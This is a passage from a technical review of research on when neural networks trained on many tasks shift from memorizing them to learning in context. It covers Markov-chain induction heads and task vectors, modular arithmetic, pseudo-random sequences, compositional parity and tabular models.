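Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, found a similar contrast between identifying and learning in networks that predict what an agent will see next. Each task is one environment, such as a maze. They trained the same model on 128 mazes and on 32,000, using 320 million images each time, and scored the predicted images by their similarity to the real ones, in decibels. After 10,000 images of context, the model trained on 128 mazes scored slightly higher in mazes seen in training, at 26.0 against 25.1. In new mazes it scored only 21.5, against 24.7 for the model trained on 32,000.

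Their theory gives a reason. A model that identifies its environment is limited in a new one by its best stored match, however long the context, just as the memorizing predictor is. For a model that instead learns the new environment from the context, the bound on the error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of the context. But as with Markov chains, learning this way takes more context. In a simpler experiment, balancing a pole on a cart, the model trained on 8,000 environments overtook the one trained on four only after more than ten steps.

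Many other recent learners work on tables, and most train on millions of synthetic ones. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, report state-of-the-art results from a more diverse generator of synthetic tables and changes to the architecture and training. But Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*, found that a single real table can be enough. They turned MNIST into a table with a row for each image and a column for each pixel. A transformer trained only on this table predicted house prices in California well.

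One table can supply many tasks, each predicting one column from some of the others. A table with ten columns gives about 5,000 tasks. Ma and colleagues kept the table fixed and varied only the number of tasks used in training. Accuracy on new tables rose from barely above chance with five tasks to good with tens of thousands. The number of rows mattered much less. A table of poker hands with a million rows but only 11 columns was far less useful for training than a table of colleges with 7,000 rows and 45 columns. All the tests used new tables, so they don't show whether the networks trained on few tasks had memorized those tasks.

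House prices are a problem for the Bayesian account of the general solution, because predicting them is hard to see as a task drawn from the distribution of MNIST pixel tasks. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Shaheen, Ma and colleagues propose instead that the network finds the rows in its context that most resemble the query and combines their labels. This procedure would work on almost any table. To support their proposal, they found that models that are better at finding relevant rows also predict better, and that forcing a model to behave more like a nearest-neighbour method does little harm.

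The training distribution may still matter. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) compares several published models and finds that those whose synthetic training tasks are more similar to the test tasks generally predict better. The models also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison cannot show that this similarity is the cause.

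## What do the circuits look like when the tasks are Markov chains?

Markov chains make it easier to study how a network computes its predictions. A transformer with only two layers can show the switch from memorizing tasks to using a general algorithm, and that algorithm is a form of counting that researchers can recognize inside the network.

### Four ways to predict a chain

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Take a chain with three states, A, B and C, that mostly runs round a cycle. The table of its probabilities, its transition matrix, has one row for each current state:

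| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| from B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| from C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the experiments, each task is one such matrix, and $K$ is the number of tasks. As in regression, researchers fix the $K$ tasks before training and sample a new sequence from one of them for every training example.

Both ideal predictors for this problem use pairs of neighbouring symbols. A network can also use cruder versions that use only the frequency of each symbol, which gives four strategies. To compare them, suppose the training set has two chains, the cycle above and a second one that goes to A with probability 0.6 and to B or C with probability 0.2 each, whatever the current state. The cycle has generated A B C A B C A, so the true probability that B comes next is 0.8.

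| Strategy | What it uses | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalize from symbols | how often each symbol has occurred | 0.30 |
| Generalize from pairs | what has followed A so far | 0.60 |
| Memorize, using symbols | stored chains, weighted by how well their long-run symbol frequencies fit | 0.54 |
| Memorize, using pairs | stored chains, weighted by how well they explain each move | 0.80 |

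Now suppose the sequence is A C B A C B A, from a new chain that runs the cycle backwards. The next symbol is C with probability 0.8. Counting pairs gives C a probability of 0.60, as before. Memorizing with pairs gives C only 0.20, because the second stored chain now fits best. The two strategies that use symbol counts make the same predictions for both sequences, because the counts haven't changed.

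### From counting symbols to counting pairs

The first experiments of this kind did not test memorization. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new chain, mostly with two or three states, for every training sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this amounts to unlimited data.

Their two-layer transformers learned in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They soon switched to predicting from symbol frequencies and then improved little for a long time, until the loss dropped quickly and they began to count pairs. A one-layer transformer never began to count pairs. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a larger transformer went through four stages, adding counts of triples in the last.

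The intermediate solution seems to slow learning. Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on chains whose long-run symbol frequencies are all equal, like those of the three-state cycle, so counting symbols is no better than guessing. These transformers learned to count pairs much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

### A map of task count and training time

Memorizing becomes possible once the list of chains is finite. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 ten-state chains. They used two tests to classify which of the four strategies each network was using at each point in training.

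The first test shuffles the symbols in the context. This preserves their frequencies but breaks up the pairs of adjacent symbols, so a network that uses those pairs should do much worse. The second test gives the network a sequence from a new chain, reconstructs the transition matrix implied by the network's predictions, and compares it with the training matrices and with an equal number of new random ones. If the network does not rely on stored chains, the reconstructed matrix should be no closer to the training matrices than to the random ones.

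Each strategy fills a connected region on a plot of the number of chains against training time. Gibson and colleagues reproduced this plot with 8 to 1,024 chains and a million training steps. For almost every number of chains, networks start by generalizing from symbol frequencies. With few chains, they then memorize, first using symbols and gradually pairs. With many chains, they switch abruptly to counting pairs. With an intermediate number, they count pairs for a while and later drift into memorizing. The same four regions appeared under many changes to the data and architecture, but a one-layer transformer again never used pairs.

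The threshold depends on when in training it is measured. After 839 steps, the networks of Park and colleagues did badly on new chains if they had trained on fewer than 64. The error dropped abruptly at 64 chains, and networks trained on more did almost equally well on seen and new chains. But for most task counts between 32 and 1,024, the networks later lost the general solution, so the same measurement later in training gives a higher threshold. Raventós and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in regression by measuring the direction of change instead.

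Park and colleagues also described each network as a weighted mixture of the four strategies, choosing the weights that best reproduced its outputs on seen chains. They then used the same weights to predict its error on new chains. The predictions closely matched the actual error, including its rise when the network went back to memorizing. With 64 chains, the weight shifted from symbol counts to pair counts and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to memorizing with pairs. The error on seen chains declined smoothly throughout, so someone watching only the training loss would have missed the shift to memorizing. A good fit does not by itself show that the network contains four separate mechanisms.

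Their experiments also help explain the early reliance on symbols. When they changed the input so that each item gave the last move as well as the current state, the network no longer had to assemble pairs itself, and the stage of memorizing with symbols disappeared.

The other is how badly memorizing networks do on new chains, and why a longer context makes them worse. As in the two-slope example, more context moves the network's predictions toward the stored task that fits best. But with ten states, the nearest stored matrix is usually further from a new one than the average of all the stored matrices is. A memorizing network therefore predicts a new chain better while its predictions are still close to that average than after they have moved to the closest match.

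### The general solution is an induction head

Gibson and colleagues then looked for the circuit, or set of connections in the network, that carries out each strategy. Their transformer has two layers, each with one attention head followed by one feedforward layer, and represents each position with 64 numbers.

In both symbol-based circuits, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence to get the symbol frequencies. In the generalizing circuit, the first feedforward layer turns these frequencies directly into a prediction, without using the current symbol. In the memorizing circuit, both feedforward layers combine the frequencies with the current symbol to retrieve a row of a stored matrix.

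Counting pairs takes both attention layers, which together form an induction head. In the sequence A B C A B C A, the first attention layer copies each symbol to the position after it, so the second and fifth positions each hold "B, preceded by A". At the final A, the second attention layer attends to these two positions because the preceding symbol was also A, and reads the B at each. If the matching positions held different symbols, it would average them, which gives the proportion of times that each symbol has followed A. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it uses every match, while the original kind retrieves only the symbol that followed the most recent one. They had seen these attention patterns in their own transformers.

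One layer is not enough because the second step searches for symbols by what came before them, and this information is only available after the first step has copied it. In Gibson and colleagues' network, the information also passes through the first feedforward layer, though an induction head doesn't strictly need that layer.

### The memorizing solution uses a task vector

The circuit that memorizes with pairs begins in the same way, by copying each symbol to the next position. The first feedforward layer then turns each pair $(s_{i-1}, s_i)$ into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer doesn't search for matches but averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The result is a task vector, from which the second feedforward layer works out the prediction $\hat\pi_n$ for the current symbol $s_n$:

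$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

Averaging over transitions is a sensible way to identify a chain, because the log-probability of a sequence under a stored chain is a sum with one term per transition. The average of these terms is therefore enough to rank the stored chains by how well they fit the sequence.

The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for its first symbol and another for its second, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs. It would then be the same for the forward and backward cycles, which have the same symbol frequencies. The circuit needs the first feedforward layer to provide this nonlinearity. Earlier analyses of in-context learning often used attention-only transformers, which have no feedforward layers.

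Researchers had already proposed both induction heads and task vectors to explain in-context learning in large language models. But according to Gibson and colleagues, no one had found a circuit that produces the task vectors in such models.

### Testing the circuits

To find these circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph with 23 connections, disabled them one at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. They disabled a connection by replacing the vector passed along it with its average over a batch of 512 sequences, which removes information specific to any one sequence. They then kept the important connections, disabled all the others at once, and corrected the resulting circuit by adding or removing single connections.

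The reduced networks still made predictions fairly close to those of the full network. Removing any of the remaining connections made the predictions worse, while restoring a removed one helped little. The memorizing circuits came from a network trained on 32 chains and the generalizing ones from a network trained on 1,024. In networks that had memorized 64 or 128 chains, the reduced circuit did not work well and recovering the performance took many more connections, so the simple diagram is incomplete for networks that memorize longer lists.

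A second experiment tested the task vector directly. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain, recorded the output of the second attention layer, and inserted that output while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network predicted according to the first chain's matrix, although every symbol in its input came from the second chain. This is strong evidence that the vector determines which stored matrix the network uses. The swap also worked with 64 and 128 chains, where the reduced circuit had failed, and in networks that memorize with symbol frequencies.

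Gibson and colleagues tested whether the task vector holds the pair frequencies themselves or only the chain's identity by training linear decoders to recover each from the vector. The results suggest that it holds the posterior over the stored chains. During training, the vector's information about the chain's identity grew towards the maximum of $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 6 bits for 64 chains.

There is less direct evidence on where the matrices are stored. Park and colleagues computed the distribution over next symbols favoured by each of the 256 neurons in the last feedforward layer of their own networks. For each row of a transition matrix, they then found the neuron with the closest distribution. In the network trained on four chains, the average divergence between a row and its closest neuron was 0.09 for the training matrices and 0.17 for new ones, so individual neurons seemed to store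 rows. With 64 chains, the averages were much closer, at 0.11 and 0.13.

Sixty-four chains have 640 rows, more than the layer has neurons, so each row cannot have its own neuron. Park and colleagues found that reconstructing a row required combining more neurons as the number of chains grew. Storage spread over many neurons is hard to distinguish from no storage, so the weak result for 64 chains is not evidence against memorizing.

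### Why the induction head forms abruptly

Networks trained on many chains predict from symbol frequencies for a long time, then suddenly learn to count pairs. To explain this, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer that could still form an induction head. Most of what it learned during training was captured by two parameters, $\delta$ and $\beta$, which both start at zero. $\delta$ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose preceding symbol matches the current one.

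In an induction head, one layer copies the preceding symbol and another searches for that copy, and either step is of little use without the other. A rough calculation suggests that the improvement in the loss depends only on the product $\beta\delta$, so the loss has no slope at the starting point. The product is positive whether $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both positive or both negative, so the calculation doesn't determine which sign they take.

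A more careful calculation gives two small biases that tilt this flat surface towards positive values. One acts on $\delta$. In a random chain, the symbol two steps ahead is slightly more likely than chance to match the current one, because some states happen to repeat often. With ten states, the average probability of a match is about 10.8% instead of 10%. The previous symbol is two steps before the one to be predicted, so attending to it helps a little even without a search.

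The other bias acts on $\beta$. Before the first layer has learned to copy the previous symbol, it averages over all the symbols so far. If B tends to follow A, the average at positions where B occurs contains slightly more A. A second layer that gives more weight to positions whose average contains more A will favour positions with B, and so predict B slightly more often after A. At position $i$, the preceding symbol makes up only $1/i$ of the average, but these contributions add up over the sequence.

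For a sequence of length $N$, the two numbers initially grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

Here $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ is roughly $\log N$, $F_1$ is about 0.08 for ten states, and $I$ is a positive constant that depends on the distribution of chains. Both numbers grow slowly and steadily for a long time while the loss hardly changes. Once they reach about one, the exponential function inside attention amplifies any further growth, and the loss falls steeply.

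Gibson and colleagues tested this by replacing the second-to-last symbol of every sequence with a random symbol, which removes the first bias. The theory predicts that $\beta$ will still grow in proportion to time $t$, but $\delta$ will now depend on $\beta$ and grow as $t^2$. Both predictions held in the simplified transformer.

Because $\beta$ grows faster, it sets the pace, and the time until the induction head forms should be proportional to

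$$\frac{N}{\log N}.$$

Sequences of 1,024 symbols should therefore take about 3.2 times as many steps as sequences of 256. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this in the simplified transformer and in a more ordinary two-layer one, but under special conditions. The second network had no first feedforward layer, and it encoded positions as fixed additions to the attention scores. It was trained to predict only the symbol after the full sequence, using plain gradient descent with momentum.

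When a network predicts every symbol in the sequence, as language models do, the theory gives $2N/(\log N)^2$ instead, and the same increase in length should take only about 2.6 times as long. Gibson and colleagues report that this prediction holds with plain gradient descent and the same way of encoding positions. Their main network used the more common AdamW optimizer and rotary position encoding, whose effects the theory does not capture. The explanation for the sudden drop may well apply to that network, but the exact scaling law has not been shown to apply.

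Edelman and colleagues had found something similar in a different simplified model, where the second layer also starts to move towards the solution before the first. This order was less clear in real transformers. Their calculation also implied that a first layer learning to look one step back should start to look three or five steps back as well, although this doesn't help. The same pattern appeared in their transformers shortly before the induction head formed.

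The induction head forms at nearly the same time regardless of the number of chains, as long as there are enough for it to form at all (about 94 in Gibson and colleagues' main setup). With fewer chains, the network starts to memorize first.

### A task vector can also generalize

Gibson and colleagues found that the memorizing circuit, which uses task vectors, can also generalize. They built a small network that contains only this circuit. It receives the pairs directly, turns each into a vector, averages the vectors and decodes the result, so it cannot form an induction head. When the network trained on enough chains and its task vector was wide enough, its loss on both seen and new chains approached that of the pair-counting predictor.

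The task vector needs about $C^2$ numbers for chains with $C$ states, or 100 for ten states. That is one for each possible pair of states, so the vector can hold every pair's frequency and the decoder can read off the ones it needs. But with few chains, the same network memorized them, even though its task vector could have held all the pair frequencies. The number of tasks can therefore determine what a circuit learns to do as well as which circuit forms.

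All four strategies still appeared on the map when Gibson and colleagues forced the two-layer transformer's second attention layer to average uniformly, which rules out an induction head. For this test, they made the network's internal vectors about 100 numbers wide. The researchers describe the requirements for this alternative circuit as much stricter than those for an induction head, and their standard network, with vectors 64 numbers wide, is too narrow to meet them. A network that matches the pair-counting predictor on new chains could therefore be using either circuit, and only inspecting its internal connections would show which.

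## Does the same switch occur in modular arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks?

Networks also switch from memorizing to generalizing in modular arithmetic, but the number of training tasks they need depends heavily on what the tasks have in common. In regression and Markov chains, the general solution is a statistical estimate that keeps improving with more examples. Modular arithmetic has exact rules, so a network that has learned the right algebra can work out a new task completely from a few examples.

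### A hidden rule modulo 29

Arithmetic modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$, so 36 modulo 29 is 7. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on rules of the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod p,$$

usually with $p = 29$. A task is one pair $(a, b)$, which makes $29^2 = 841$ tasks in all. The network reads up to 32 examples, each with an $x$, a $y$ and a $z$, and predicts every $z$ from the examples before it. It never sees $a$ or $b$. If the hidden rule has $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, a short prompt could contain these numbers:

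| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 26 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | ? |

The last input is the sum of the two above it, so its answer is the sum of their answers. That gives 26 + 7 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Applying the rule directly gives 27 + 35 = 62, which also leaves 4. Two examples determine the answer to every query, unless one input is a multiple of the other.

Memorizing therefore brings little advantage, even on seen tasks. One example rules out all but about one in 29 tasks, so a network that has memorized 256 tasks has about nine candidates left after one example and usually only the right one after two. The general solution also needs two examples to determine the answer. The ideal memorizing predictor and the ideal general predictor therefore differ noticeably only at the start of each sequence.

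### How many tasks it takes

He et al. kept some tasks out of training and, separately, some of the input pairs $(x, y)$. Besides accuracy on the training data, they could then test the network on new pairs in training tasks, on training pairs in new tasks, and on new pairs in new tasks. They counted a test as passed at 75% accuracy and distinguished four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Seen task, new inputs | New task, seen inputs | New task, new inputs |
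|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorization | fails | fails | fails |
| In-distribution generalization | passes | fails | fails |
| Out-of-distribution memorization | fails | passes | fails |
| Out-of-distribution generalization | passes | passes | passes |

The memorizing predictor in the regression experiments corresponds to in-distribution generalization, because it applies a stored rule to new inputs. In-distribution memorization is even narrower, since the network answers correctly only on inputs it was trained on.

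A six-layer network solved new tasks once it had trained on at least 256 tasks, or 30% of all possible tasks. With exactly 256, however, it lost much of this ability with further training. Networks needed more tasks for the larger primes 37 and 47. Raventós and colleagues found a far higher threshold for regression, just under $2^{15}$ tasks, but their tasks came from an infinite family, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

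As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training data fell. He et al. take this as a sign that the network had stopped choosing from stored tasks and had begun to work out the rule from the examples. An exact general solution would lose almost no accuracy, so the network must also have carried out its new method imperfectly. They suggest that the network could no longer store all its tasks. But 256 pairs of numbers are very little for a network with roughly 19 million weights to store, so any limit must be in how it uses the stored tasks.

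Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the experiment with 32 to 512 tasks. Accuracy on new tasks was again high from 256 tasks upwards if the inputs had appeared in training. When the inputs were also new, accuracy was high only at the largest task counts and depended on the share of inputs used in training and on the training method. They also estimated how much the predictions would vary across different weights that fit the training data. This uncertainty dropped sharply at 256 tasks, so it could help detect the switch without the correct answers.

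The figure of 256 comes from a carefully arranged training set. He et al. chose tasks in groups of four that share values of $a$ and $b$, included every task equally often in each batch, and gave all tasks the same inputs. Without this arrangement, the loss typically got stuck at about 3.0, not far below the 3.4 that a network gets by guessing. Even with it, a four-layer network trained on 256 tasks learned six of them almost immediately and the rest only after a plateau, much like the image classifiers of Kirsch et al.

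### Two ways to solve a new task

The shallowest network that solved new tasks had two layers. It went from in-distribution memorization to solving new tasks without first learning to apply its stored rules to new inputs. Its solution was cruder than a four-layer network's.

The two-layer network relied on what He and colleagues call ratio matching. If the query is a multiple of an earlier example's input, the network multiplies that example's answer by the same factor. In the prompt above, the query (4, 8) is twice (2, 4), so its answer is twice 26, or 23 modulo 29. The query (9, 7) is not a multiple of either example, so ratio matching cannot solve it. The ratio between $x$ and $y$ can take 30 values, so ten random examples cover about 29% of queries and 31 examples cover about 65%.

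The four-layer network also used ratio matching when it had only one or two examples. With about ten, it switched to modular regression, which adds up multiples of several examples to reach the query, as in the sum that solved (9, 7). He and colleagues inferred this by checking which of the 841 possible queries each network answered correctly. In long sequences, the four-layer network performed well even when about 40% of the example answers were wrong, which suggests that it combines many examples instead of relying on two.

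Both methods require multiplication modulo 29. In the two-layer network, one attention head in the first layer attends only to the current number and the two before it. He et al. reduced this head's outputs for all input pairs $(x, y)$ to two dimensions and found a circle made up of smaller circles. The value of $x$ determines which small circle a pair is on, and $y$ determines its position on that circle.

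The numbers go around these circles in the order of the powers of 27 modulo 29. These powers run through every number from 1 to 28 before they repeat, so each number has its own place. The number 4 is in place 2, because $27^2$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 29, and the number 2 is in place 15. Multiplying numbers adds their places, as with ordinary logarithms. Doubling a number therefore moves it 15 places around the circle, so 4 moves from place 2 to place 17, where 8 is. Zero has no logarithm and lies at the centre.

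A head in the second layer compares examples. It also produces circles, but their arrangement changes with the hidden rule, so this head must carry information about the task. In networks trained on too few tasks, the patterns in the first layer were much less regular. The evidence for these circuits comes mostly from such patterns, so it is weaker than the evidence from Markov chains, where Gibson and colleagues swapped task vectors. How the feedforward layers carry out the additions for modular regression remains unclear.

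### Pseudo-random numbers

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used sequences in which each number determines the next:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m.$$

A task is one choice of $a$, $c$ and $m$. With $a = 5$, $c = 3$ and $m = 8$, the sequence starting at 1 is 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, and then it repeats. In binary, these numbers are 001, 000, 011, 010, 101, 100, 111 and 110. The last digit repeats every two steps, the middle digit every four and the first digit every eight. A network can therefore copy the last digits from earlier in the sequence without inferring $a$ or $c$.

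When all sequences had the same modulus $m$, a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to predict sequences with new values of $a$ and $c$. It looks back by the largest power of two that fits in the context, copies the digits that repeat over that distance, and uses other positions to predict the remaining digits.

New moduli were harder and required at least three layers. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of moduli in the training set and very little on the number of values of $a$ and $c$, so counting every combination of modulus, $a$ and $c$ as a separate task would be misleading. Tao and colleagues found that about $m/4$ training moduli (512 for $m = 2{,}048$) were enough for good results. This figure is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a threshold, because they don't show the measurements behind it, and the network they examined in detail had trained on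 only 128 moduli.

That network estimates the modulus from the largest number so far, since every number in the sequence is smaller than $m$. To test this, Tao and colleagues took the output of the attention head that makes this estimate from a sequence with modulus 1,024 and inserted it while the network processed a sequence with modulus 2,048. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Other heads group numbers by their remainders after division by small primes such as 2, 3 and 7, and disabling one of these heads mostly harmed predictions of the digits that depend on its prime.

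If a training sequence repeats within the context, the network can copy earlier terms, so the sequence teaches it nothing about the rule. Networks trained only on sequences with short periods failed on new moduli, while those trained only on sequences with long periods succeeded.

### Learning 100,000 tasks from fewer than 100

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied tasks that consist of $T$ steps, with $D$ options at each step. With 10 options at each of five steps, there are $10^5 = 100{,}000$ tasks, but they contain only 50 different parts. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that a suitable learner can solve the whole family, with at most a 2% chance of failure, after training on

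$$n = D \ln(100\,DT)$$

randomly chosen tasks. In the example, this is $10 \times \ln 5{,}000$, or about 86 tasks.

The $n$ above comes from bounding the chance that some part, meaning a given option at a given step, never appears in training. A random task lacks a given part with probability $1 - 1/D$, so the chance that $n$ tasks all lack it is at most $e^{-n/D}$. The chance that any of the $DT$ parts is missing is then at most $DT e^{-n/D}$, which equals 1% for this $n$. Once every part has appeared, a new task only recombines familiar parts.

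The theorem assumes that the learner sees the output of every step, has unlimited data for each training task and gets enough examples of the new one. It also assumes that the options can be told apart by their outputs. It proves that a learner with these abilities exists, but not that training would turn a transformer into one.

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this with parity functions. The input is a string of $d$ bits, of which $k$ are secret, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the secret bits are 1. If the input is 10110 and the secret bits are the first, third and fifth, their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. The examples give only this answer in one version of the task, while in the other they give the parity after each secret bit, here 1, 0, 0. Writing out intermediate results like this is called chain of thought.

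With chain of thought and 15 bits, about 122 training tasks were enough for over 95% accuracy on new ones. This number hardly changed as the secret grew from three bits to seven, although the number of possible tasks rose from 455 to 6,435. With three secret bits and input lengths $d$ of 10, 15 and 20 bits, the number of training tasks needed grew roughly as $d \ln d$, as the theorem suggests. A linear classifier predicted the secret bit for each step from the network's internal vectors with at least 91% accuracy, which supports the idea that the network identifies one part at a time.

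The switch did not occur without the intermediate results. In an experiment with ten bits, two of them secret, accuracy on new tasks stayed only slightly above chance, however many training tasks the network had. Bhattamishra and colleagues had found the same in 2024. According to the theory, this may be because a single-step task has no parts to share with other tasks, so each secret is a separate option. But only 45 such tasks exist, so the experiment cannot show what would happen with thousands. Chance accuracy on new tasks could also mean either that the network memorized its training tasks or that it learned nothing.

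### Which tasks are in the training set

The guarantee covers randomly chosen tasks and can fail when the choice is biased. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a network on parity tasks with ten bits and three secret bits, but left out every task in which bit 5 was the second secret bit. If the secret bits are in increasing order, this removes 20 of the 120 tasks and leaves 100, more than the 80 or so that the formula requires. Accuracy on the missing tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing, even though the network had seen bit 5 in first and third place.

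A second experiment left out every task whose secret included both bit 4 and bit 6. The network reached 96.2% accuracy on these tasks because it had seen each bit in the relevant places, though never both together. For this family of tasks, generalization depends on whether the training tasks cover every option at every step.

Two other families of tasks gave similar results but needed more training tasks than the formula gives. In one, a task is a sequence of additions and multiplications applied to a string of bits from left to right. A few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of over 33 million tasks, while the formula gives about 17. In the other, a task is a chain of languages through which the network translates a word, for example from English to French to German. The number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain instead of its logarithm.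 Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this happens because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right about 90% of the time.

### Families with a gradual change

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* includes experiments on functions that are weighted sums of ten products of two inputs, such as $x_1 x_4$ or $x_2^2$. Ten inputs give 55 such products, so there are about 29 billion possible sets of ten. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal counted each set as one task, because the weights change with every sequence, and they trained networks on between 10 and 5,000 sets.

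Networks trained on few sets did badly on new ones. As the number of training sets grew, the networks gradually approached least squares applied to all 55 products, and then Lasso, a version of least squares that favours solutions in which most weights are zero. Lasso needs fewer examples because it uses the fact that only ten products matter. Meanwhile, the error on seen sets rose until it equalled the error on new ones. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal report similar results for Fourier series, which are sums of sine and cosine waves.

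They describe no sharp switch, but this doesn't rule out a threshold. The error curve for linear regression was gradual too, and Raventós and colleagues found the threshold there only by varying the amount of data per task. In all their experiments with urns, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks went from memorizing to generalizing when trained on more tasks.

### What the tasks have in common

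A network can solve a new task only if the training tasks contain something that carries over to it. In each family, this is a different piece of structure:

| Family | What changes between tasks | What the network must discover |
|---|---|---|
| Modular rules | $a$ and $b$ | How to multiply and add modulo 29 |
| Pseudo-random numbers | $a$, $c$ and $m$ | Which digits repeat, and how this depends on the modulus |
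| Parity with steps | The secret bits | Each step combines the previous result with one more bit |
| Bit arithmetic | The operations | Each step either adds or multiplies |
| Translation chains | The languages | How to translate a word into each language |
| Sums of products | The ten products and their weights | The 55 possible products, and that only ten matter |
| Fourier series | The waves and their weights | The possible sine and cosine waves |
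| Urns | The mix of balls | The counts of each colour are enough, whatever their order |

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) presents a theory of the order in which a network learns the structure of its training tasks. In a simplified model, the network first learns what the tasks have in common and then, much more quickly, learns what distinguishes them, so more diverse tasks speed up training. But in the image experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, more tasks made the initial plateau longer. The two findings may be compatible, because the theory measures diversity by the directions in which tasks vary, while Kirsch and colleagues counted separately scrambled datasets.

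## Is it the number of tasks that matters, or how they are spread?

A training set can contain a million regression tasks and still cover little of the space of possible tasks, if their vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks and kept the distribution of tasks fixed, so their results don't show how coverage affects the threshold, but later experiments vary coverage directly.

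### Training on part of the task space

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear regression with ten coefficients. Each task is a coefficient vector of length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks come only from a cap of this sphere, made up of all vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction. On a globe with the North Pole as the fixed direction, a cap with $\phi$ = 90° is the northern hemisphere, one with 120° reaches down to 30° south, and one with 180° covers the whole globe.

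They trained a ten-layer transformer on each of 12 caps, from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Every training sequence used a freshly drawn vector, about 7.4 million in total, so the network could not rely on memorizing a short list of tasks. They then tested each network on narrow bands of the sphere at increasing distances from the pole, with 50 examples per sequence.

Networks trained on tasks from a cap of the sphere narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. At about 120° and above, the error was low and nearly the same across the whole sphere, including the part left out of training. Adding noise with variance 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135°. Both figures are approximate because the cap widths tested were 15° apart.

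Goddard and colleagues found the change near 120° in both three and ten dimensions. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the share covered can't explain the threshold. The threshold also stayed near 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers. It did vary with the type of problem. A classification version gave about 135°, and a nonlinear one gave about 60° or 135°, depending on how they drew the parameters.

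### Beyond the generalizing predictor

In this setup, the generalizing predictor's prior covers only the cap, so every vector outside it has zero probability. Given many examples from a task outside the cap, the predictor converges to the closest vector in the cap, much as the memorizing predictor converges to the closest stored slope.

If the training tasks come from a 120° cap, the closest vector in the cap to a task at the opposite pole is 60° away. Using that vector gives an expected squared error of $2 - 2\cos 60° = 1$, the same as always answering zero, so a network that solves this task must be using a different procedure. Near the opposite pole, even networks trained on caps of 45° or more had a lower error than an ideal predictor that uses the closest vector in the training cap, although they were still far from solving the tasks.

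Above the threshold, the networks performed much like least squares. Below it, networks trained on caps of up to about 90° beat least squares inside their own caps when given few examples, because they could use what they had learned about the vector's likely direction. With many examples, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on its own cap.

This suggests a reason for the change. Without noise, ten examples determine the ten coefficients, so knowing the cap helps only with the first few predictions in a sequence, and helps less when the cap is wide. With noise, knowing the cap helps for longer, which fits the higher threshold of 135°. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would produce the behaviour they observed.

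### Two meanings of "solves new tasks"

A network can solve new tasks from the region it was trained on, or it can also solve tasks from outside that region. The two ideal predictors and least squares show the difference:

| Predictor | Seen task | New task inside the cap | Task outside the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Best | Poor with few stored tasks | Poor |
| Generalizing, for the cap | Good | Best | Poor |
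| Least squares | Good with enough examples | Good with enough examples | Good with enough examples |

A threshold measured on new tasks from the training distribution, like that of Raventós and colleagues, is weak evidence of how a network will do on tasks outside it. The networks trained on narrow caps had seen millions of tasks and did well on new ones from the same cap, but they failed on tasks outside it. In the parity experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues, 100 training tasks were also not enough when the tasks left out of training all shared a feature absent from the training tasks. The transfer from MNIST to other image sets, by contrast, was a test outside the training distribution.

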